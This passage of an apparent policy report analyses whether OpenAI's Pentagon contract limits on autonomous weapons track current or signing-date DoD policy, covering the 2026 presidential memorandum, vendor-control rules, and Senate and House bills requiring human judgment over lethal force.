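OpenAI could argue that the date shows which edition of the Directive the negotiators meant, so "Department policy" one sentence earlier must mean that edition too. The Pentagon's lawyers could reply that the negotiators could have dated that reference as well and chose not to. The date may also be just part of the citation, since military writers routinely date the documents they cite.

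The surveillance terms that OpenAI added on 2 March are better protected against a change of policy than its weapons terms. They still mention applicable laws, but the contract itself bans intentional domestic surveillance, whether or not another rule requires it to. OpenAI published no comparable wording for weapons.

### The contract-law argument against it

Howard and Versweyveld argued that OpenAI's reading also conflicts with about 150 years of Supreme Court decisions. In their view, "lawful" means lawful when a party carries out the contract, not when the parties sign it. In their main example, a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free lifetime passes in 1871 to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, the railroad stopped honoring the Mottleys' passes, and the Court ruled in 1911 that the couple could not enforce the deal.

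Howard and Versweyveld also argue that a government cannot sign away its power to change the law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), regulators had promised healthy savings banks favorable accounting if they took over failing ones, and Congress then abolished that treatment. The banks' contracts required them to comply with "all applicable statutes". They compare the banks' wording to OpenAI's "consistent with applicable law", and say it obliged the banks to obey later laws but did not preserve the old ones.

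A "freezing clause" ties a contract to the law as it stood on the date of signing. Such clauses are found mostly in international investment agreements. Howard and Versweyveld saw none in the published wording, and they doubted that a court would enforce one against the US government.

The missing clause is the strongest part of this argument. The court cases fit less well, because OpenAI isn't asking anyone to break a new law. If the Pentagon dropped its standard of human judgment next year, it could still apply the old standard whenever it used OpenAI's model, because a looser policy would permit more weapons without requiring anyone to use them. A contract can forbid things that the law allows, just as a lease can forbid dogs in a city that allows them. *Winstar* even helps OpenAI a little, because the Court held the government liable to the banks for breaking its promise. A well-drafted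 freeze might therefore be useful, even if it only gave OpenAI a claim for damages or a reason to leave.

The Directive is also easier to change than a statute because, as the LawAI researcher Bullock pointed out, the Pentagon can change its own policies whenever it wants. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, called the wording after "all lawful use" mostly "window dressing", and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed that view.

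Mulligan's statement comes closest to a reply. The intention she described would help OpenAI in court if the Pentagon's negotiators had shared it, but she spoke only for her own company. The unpublished parts of the contract might also contain a freezing clause. Howard and Versweyveld thought this unlikely, since OpenAI presumably published the language that helped it most.

Even if OpenAI is right, the freeze preserves very little, because the 2023 Directive doesn't require anyone to approve a strike. The freeze would keep the Directive's testing rules and, if "human control" includes human judgment, its standard for human judgment.

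### What Trump ordered in June

Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gives Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an updated Directive, and requires a review every year after that. This makes OpenAI's claim more important, because the policy its clause is based on could now change several times during a contract.

Trump gave few instructions about the new text. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general policy, which calls for faster adoption and fewer barriers, but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to supervising a weapon than to approving its targets. The memorandum criticizes America's competitors for lacking "appropriate human oversight",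 but it doesn't require Hegseth to keep the Directive's standard of human judgment.

The memorandum also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and its associated guidance. A framework published with Biden's memorandum banned certain uses of AI, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. EPIC complained that the new memorandum has no such framework. Trump did order a replacement policy on the governance of AI in national security systems within 90 days, so the gap may have been temporary.

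If any of the 2024 rules required human control over a weapon and applied to the Pentagon, OpenAI's clause covered that weapon in February. On Howard and Versweyveld's reading, that protection ended when the president rescinded the rules on 5 June, even though no one amended the contract. On OpenAI's reading, the protection survived, but OpenAI would have to persuade the Pentagon to follow a rescinded policy.

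### The rule against vendor control

Trump also ordered agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on. The text includes the condition "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", but it is unclear which of these actions the condition covers.

If the condition covers only modifications, no company is allowed to have the power to block use of its system, even if the government consents. That conflicts directly with OpenAI's claim to control its own safety software, because a classifier that blocks a request to assign drones to targets blocks a use of the system. A stricter classifier installed during a war might also degrade the system.

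If the condition covers the whole list, the two are compatible. The Pentagon signed a contract for a system with safety software, so it arguably knew about the software and approved it. OpenAI could also argue that a refusal built into the product is part of what the Pentagon bought, not a power the company holds over the Pentagon. This reading is more practical, because every commercial model refuses some requests.

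If updates to the classifiers in OpenAI's safety software need the government's approval, the classifiers can still stop an officer who uses the model against Pentagon policy. They are much less useful against something the Pentagon itself wants to do, because officials could reject an update that would block it. OpenAI presents the software as protection that doesn't depend on the government's good faith, and a veto over updates would remove much of that protection.

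One way to comply with the rule is to freeze the model, as Michael said the Pentagon had done with Claude. If the Pentagon did the same with OpenAI's model, OpenAI could not shut it off in the middle of a battle, but it also could not update its classifiers or use them to check for violations.

Anthropic's old arrangement fits this part of the memorandum better than OpenAI's, because a usage policy cannot disable anything. But Hegseth's January memo would still exclude Anthropic's ban. Rewriting the Directive would not change Anthropic's definition, but the Pentagon can refuse to sign a contract that contains it.

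The memorandum requires agency heads, as far as the law permits, to terminate contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts under which those companies work as subcontractors. They may terminate for default, meaning the company broke its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the targets as companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". That description is broader than the text, which doesn't cover a company that only wishes to set limits or refuses once. But agency heads decide what counts as a pattern, so a supplier would be unwise to rely on the difference.

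Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operational needs, and must report each one to the White House. The Pentagon could therefore keep using a model while trying to replace its supplier.

### The missing update

No updated Directive was public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or he may have issued a text without publishing it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is marked on its title page as cleared for public release, so a delay seems more likely than an unpublished update. But Trump's memorandum also called for a classified annex, which could contain some of the new rules on autonomy.

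The Pentagon has announced other changes in the meantime. Vincent reported that Hegseth, in his speech on 30 September, introduced new career paths for troops who specialize in autonomous systems, along with a project on future warfare co-directed by Elon Musk, Palmer Luckey of Anduril and Newt Gingrich. Neither that report nor Vincent's December article on the Autonomous Warfare Command mentions a revised Directive.

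People outside the Pentagon expected very different things from the update. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June to warn against a rushed revision that would speed up fielding, compress testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, he asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops and whether an enemy might deliberately cause an accident to turn allies against US bases. He asked for answers by 26 June. He had received no reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

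Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons and that his team had written the 2023 text to adapt to new technology. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thought any policy on AI might be out of date within six months. CSIS wanted the new definition to include targeting software, while Just Security wanted the existing categories tightened.

How each of these changes would affect OpenAI's contract sentence depends on whether the sentence follows current policy or the policy in force at signing. None of them would change Anthropic's definition.

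| Possible change to the Directive | OpenAI's sentence if it follows current policy | OpenAI's sentence if fixed at signing |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each strike | Bars the model from independently directing any weapon the new rule covers | No change |
| The Pentagon drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Loses the broad reading of "human control"; still covers nuclear weapons while the 2022 policy stands | Keeps the broad reading, if that reading was ever right |
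| Targeting software counts as a weapon | Could treat a program that directs drones from a data center as an autonomous weapon, but still applies only where a rule requires human control | Probably no change |
| Supervised weapons no longer count as autonomous | Probably no longer covers a supervised ship's gun or base laser | No change |

The first row shows a drawback of OpenAI's position. If the contract did fix the rules at signing, a later, stricter policy would not strengthen the clause. The company presumably wants the 2023 rules to be a minimum, with any later, stricter rules also applying. Negotiators could have added a sentence saying so, but the published wording doesn't include one.

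OpenAI's headline promise has a similar weakness. The company hasn't defined "autonomous weapons systems". If it uses the Directive's definition, narrowing that definition would narrow the promise.

### The Senate committee's text

Congress could make some of these rules law, so that the Pentagon could not change them on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets military policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

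The committee then listed what the weapons must have:

- a way for human operators to supervise them, with enough data to monitor what they are doing
- a means of intervening or ending an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets

The text would also put the Directive's review process into law, set criteria for testing, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so the office might struggle to do this well.

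The text bans using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't ban using AI to choose the targets of nuclear weapons, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft also essentially bans using the technology to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Calling this a "ban on killer robots" overstates it, since the Arms Control Association reported that the committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. NOTUS noted that the text doesn't explain what the required judgment would look like. The list of features helps with designing weapons but doesn't establish how much a commander must know before launching one.

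### Rival bills

Much of the committee's language came from a bill that Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026. The bill would require a way for people "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behave in unintended or illegal ways. The Directive already has a similar principle for AI, but the Pentagon can revise it. The bill would also have the Pentagon categorize each autonomous weapon by the level of human judgment needed to limit the risk to troops and civilians. This comes closer than the Directive to specifying how much judgment is enough, though the Pentagon would still set the levels.

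The committee also used substantial parts of a bill on human judgment in the use of force that Mark Kelly developed with a House colleague and introduced in the U.S. Senate on 4 June 2026. Adam Schiff's Senate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill that would subject any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" means oversight alone would be enough, so an operator who watched the weapon and could stop it would probably satisfy the bill. Missile defense, Michael's favorite example, would be exempt. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), probably the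 same bill, would also require a report on how far the bill's procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force.

The House bill would do more about targeting software than any of the three wordings. For five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This check might have saved the school in Minab if somebody had used recent photographs or the school's website. But the outdated military database was also a non-AI source, and checking the target against it would have confirmed the mistake.

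### Where the Senate bill stands

The committee voted 18 to 9 to advance the whole defense bill, and the House Armed Services Committee had already advanced its own version by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk. Both chambers must pass their bills, agree on a common text and pass that before it goes to the president.

The Senate bill stalled in July. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that on 14 July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end debate on whether to take up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. The last action listed is another motion to take it up, on 27 July. The bill's exact status in December is unclear, but it had probably not become law by the end of November. Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026) reported that the committee's draft would create such a command, and the Project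 Agincourt memo of 30 November still treated legislation for one as something Congress might not pass. The provisions on weapons could also change or disappear in negotiations with the House.

### What the Senate text would change for each company

If Congress enacted the committee's text, OpenAI's clause would gain the most. Its limit applies where law requires human control, and the text would require supervision, a means of intervention and a fail-safe for manual control. That is much closer to requiring human control than anything in the Directive. OpenAI could then argue that its model may not independently direct a drone that no operator can stop. The Pentagon could answer that the law requires only that control be possible, not that anybody use it. Even so, the clause would have a plausible application to conventional weapons, which it mostly lacks now.

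OpenAI would need the clause to follow current law to get this benefit, so it would have to abandon Mulligan's reading or treat the rules at signing as a minimum. The Pentagon would have to obey the statute under either reading, but if the clause follows current law, a violation might also breach the contract and let OpenAI terminate it.

The nuclear ban would not widen the clause much, because the 2022 policy already triggers it for nuclear weapons. But the ban would make that part of the clause secure, since the Pentagon can revise a policy by itself but would need Congress to repeal a law.

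Anthropic's definition would stay the same, but the law might make part of its limit unnecessary. A weapon that takes people out of the loop entirely would probably conflict with a legal requirement for human supervision and intervention. If the Pentagon could not lawfully field such a weapon, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would not let it use Claude to run one.

This depends on how strictly lawyers read the requirements. A strict reading would bar the Pentagon from using a munition that searches for targets without a radio link, like the V2U, because it cannot receive an order to stop. A looser reading might allow a weapon that ends its own attack when something goes wrong, in which case Anthropic's limit would still prohibit something the law allows. The committee seems more likely to have intended the looser reading, because it wants the Pentagon to use more of these weapons.

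If Congress enacted the text, it would also prevent Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board or a new edition of the Directive from removing the standard of human judgment. The Pentagon would still have a good deal of freedom to decide what level of judgment is appropriate.
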